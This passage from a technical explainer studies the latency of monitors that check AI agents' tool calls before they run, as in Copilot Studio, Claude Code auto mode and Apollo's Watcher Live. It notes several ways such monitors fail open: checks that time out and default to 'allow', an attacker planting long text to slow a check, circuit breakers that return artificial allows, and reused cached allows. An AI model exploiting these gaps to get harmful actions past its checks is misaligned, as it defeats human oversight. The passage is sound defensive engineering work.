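|---|---|---|
| Allow | *m*(1 − *τ*) + *τ* | *f*(1 − *τ*) |
| Block | *m*(1 − *τ*) | *f*(1 − *τ*) + *τ* |

The worked example had a miss rate of 17% and a false-block rate of 0.4%. If 1% of checks time out, allowing those calls raises the miss rate to 17.8%. Blocking them lowers it to 16.8% but more than triples the false-block rate, to 1.4%. If 1 call in 1,000 is harmful, blocking all calls whose checks time out stops 999 harmless calls for each harmful one, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least as bad as 999 false blocks.

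That calculation favors allowing calls whose checks time out, but it depends on harmful calls taking no longer to check than others. In a two-stage design they do take longer, because the first stage flags most of them for a second check. An attacker may also be able to slow a check by planting a very long text.

In Microsoft Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, a customer can connect an outside verifier that receives every tool call before it runs. Microsoft's instructions for developers require the verifier to answer in less than 1,000 ms. Otherwise, the agent runs the tool as if the answer had been "allow". Allowing the call is the default for both late answers and errors, but an administrator can choose to block it instead. The security company CrowdStrike, whose product can serve as the verifier, confirms in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* that the chosen setting applies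 after one second.

If the limit includes network time, a verifier with a 90 ms round trip has 910 ms left for the check on a reused connection and 730 ms on a new one. In Ge's tests, GPT-4o-mini's median time was just over a second, so more than half its verdicts would arrive too late.

The two-stage verifier would do even worse. It takes 1,630 ms on every call its first stage flags, so all of those calls would time out. The default setting would let them all run, so the verifier would stop nothing. The other setting would block them all, which would give the error rates of auto mode's first stage alone, 8.5% false blocks and 6.6% misses. To avoid both results, the provider would have to make its final decision within one second.

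The provider might not notice the problem from its own records. If its verifier returns a block verdict after 1,200 ms, the server logs a correct block, but the agent has already run the tool. The team therefore has to match verdicts with what the harness did.

Other products handle failures differently.

- Claude Code users can add their own checks, called hooks, which are separate from auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a check that calls a web service has 600 s to answer by default before Claude Code cancels it, so a hung check can hold up an agent for ten minutes. If such a check fails, the action goes ahead unless the user has chosen "block".
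- Auto mode itself can deny a call without a verdict from its model. A team that counts every denial as the model's decision will get the model's error rates wrong.
- When Codex's reviewer times out, OpenAI has the agent told that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. For developers who build their own agents for cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

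Outages can cause many timeouts at once. Torchia's proxy blocked any request whose check timed out. At two one morning, the judge model's provider limited traffic, three checks in a row timed out, and the agent could do nothing for three minutes. It isn't clear whether the log's 18 false blocks include timeouts. If they don't, and about eight harmless requests timed out, counting those would raise the false-block rate from 2.1% to 3.1%.

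*Circuit Breaker*, the documentation for a client of a scanning service called AIRS, describes the opposite choice. After a set number of consecutive failures (five in the sample settings), the client stops calling the service for a while and returns an artificial "allow" for each request. This keeps the agent working, but the miss rate is 100% until the service recovers. If the log doesn't mark these results, they look the same as real verdicts.

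### Time limits and retries

AWS's *AGENTPERF06-BP02 Implement efficient tool invocation patterns* suggests setting the limit for a tool call at two to three times its p95. For the two-stage verifier, that gives 3.3 to 4.9 s, which leaves enough time for the second stage. But if the first stage improved and flagged only 4% of calls, the p95 would fall to 130 ms, the limit would fall to between 260 and 390 ms, and every second-stage check would time out. When a verifier has a known slow path, setting the limit from the delays of that path alone is safer.

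The harness can also retry a late check, but retries can make an overloaded verifier even slower. In Brooker's simulation, the server was busy 80% of the time and always caught up after a slow request. He then had clients retry any request that took longer than 15 ms. The retries added load, which caused more late answers and more retries, and the queue grew without limit. AWS recommends at most two or three retries, with increasingly long and partly random pauses between them.

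Dean and Barroso describe a more careful method, the hedged request. The client sends a second copy to another server only if the first has taken longer than 95% of requests normally do, then uses whichever answer arrives first. In a Google test that read 1,000 values from a database, a similar rule with a fixed 10 ms wait cut the p99.9 from 1,800 ms to 74 ms and added 2% to the number of requests. Hedging helps when one server is busy, but it would not speed up the two-stage verifier, because both copies would need the second stage.

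### Ways to shorten the wait

**Skipping low-risk calls.** Letting fixed rules settle low-risk calls reduces the added delay. Brex reports that in one production use of its CrabTrap proxy, fixed rules decided more than 97% of requests within microseconds, and only the rest went to a language model. In the 30-call example, suppose local rules settle 55% of the calls. If those calls were as likely as the others to need the second stage, the added delay would fall from 7.7 s to about 3.5 s. If none of them would have needed it, which is more realistic for routine calls, the delay would fall only to about 5.6 s. But the verifier can't catch harm in the calls it skips, as happened with the project edits in Ji and colleagues' test.

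**Running the check alongside the agent's work.** A 1.6-second check adds no delay if the agent has two seconds of other work to do meanwhile. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs checks on the user's input in parallel by default, but OpenAI warns that the agent may have already run tools by the time a check finds a problem. A harness can prevent this by letting the model start work but holding its first tool call until the check finishes, so a late block wastes only some computation. An action verifier can overlap less with the agent's work because the call it judges is usually the agent's next step. Claude Code can run a user's own check in the background while the action goes ahead, but the check then can't prevent that action.

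If an agent repeats a call, the harness could reuse a cached verdict. This is safe only if the request, the arguments and any files the call depends on, such as a build script, are unchanged. A wrong "allow" would also apply to every repetition. Dean and Barroso say that caching doesn't directly help with the slowest requests. Unfamiliar calls, which have no cached verdict, are also the most likely to need a second stage. Caching the model's processing of a fixed prompt is safer, because the model still judges each call afresh.

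Running the verifier in the agent's own region saves 88 ms per check, or 2.6 s over 30 checks, and leaves about 5.1 s of added delay, but the team then has to run the verifier in every region where it has agents. According to the unofficial notes *Claude Code Auto Mode*, Anthropic moved auto mode's verifier to the server side by default in September 2026. That may have saved some network time. When Anthropic introduced the feature in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it said only that auto mode may have a small effect on the delay of tool calls.

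Apollo Research found that removing tool outputs, which make up most of its monitor's input, cut delay and cost considerably and made the monitor only slightly less accurate. Removing the agent's own messages also reduced accuracy. Anthropic, however, had found that its verifier did worse on overeager actions when it received those messages, so teams would need to test the effect of removing them on their own verifiers.

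### Delays measured in Watcher Live

*Announcing Watcher Live* describes Apollo Research's monitor for coding agents, which combines several of these methods in three steps. Fixed rules settle 55% of actions on Apollo's own traffic. A fast model examines the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a slower, more capable model, which makes the final decision.

Apollo measured delay on 7,500 tool calls from its own recent coding sessions and the catch rate on a separate set of synthetic attacks.

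| | Default | Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay | 6–8% | 8–12% |
| Added cost | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| High-severity actions caught | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| Slower model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Lite sends fewer actions to a cheaper model, yet it adds more delay and catches less. Apollo doesn't explain the extra delay, but one possibility is that Sonnet writes longer answers before reaching a verdict.

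The percentages are relative to session length, so the default setting would add 36 to 48 s to a ten-minute session. They will differ for agents that work at another speed. The 7.7 s from the 30-call example would be about 6% of a two-minute task but 26% of a 30-second one. If a faster model halved the time an agent spent on everything else, the percentage added by the same checks would double.
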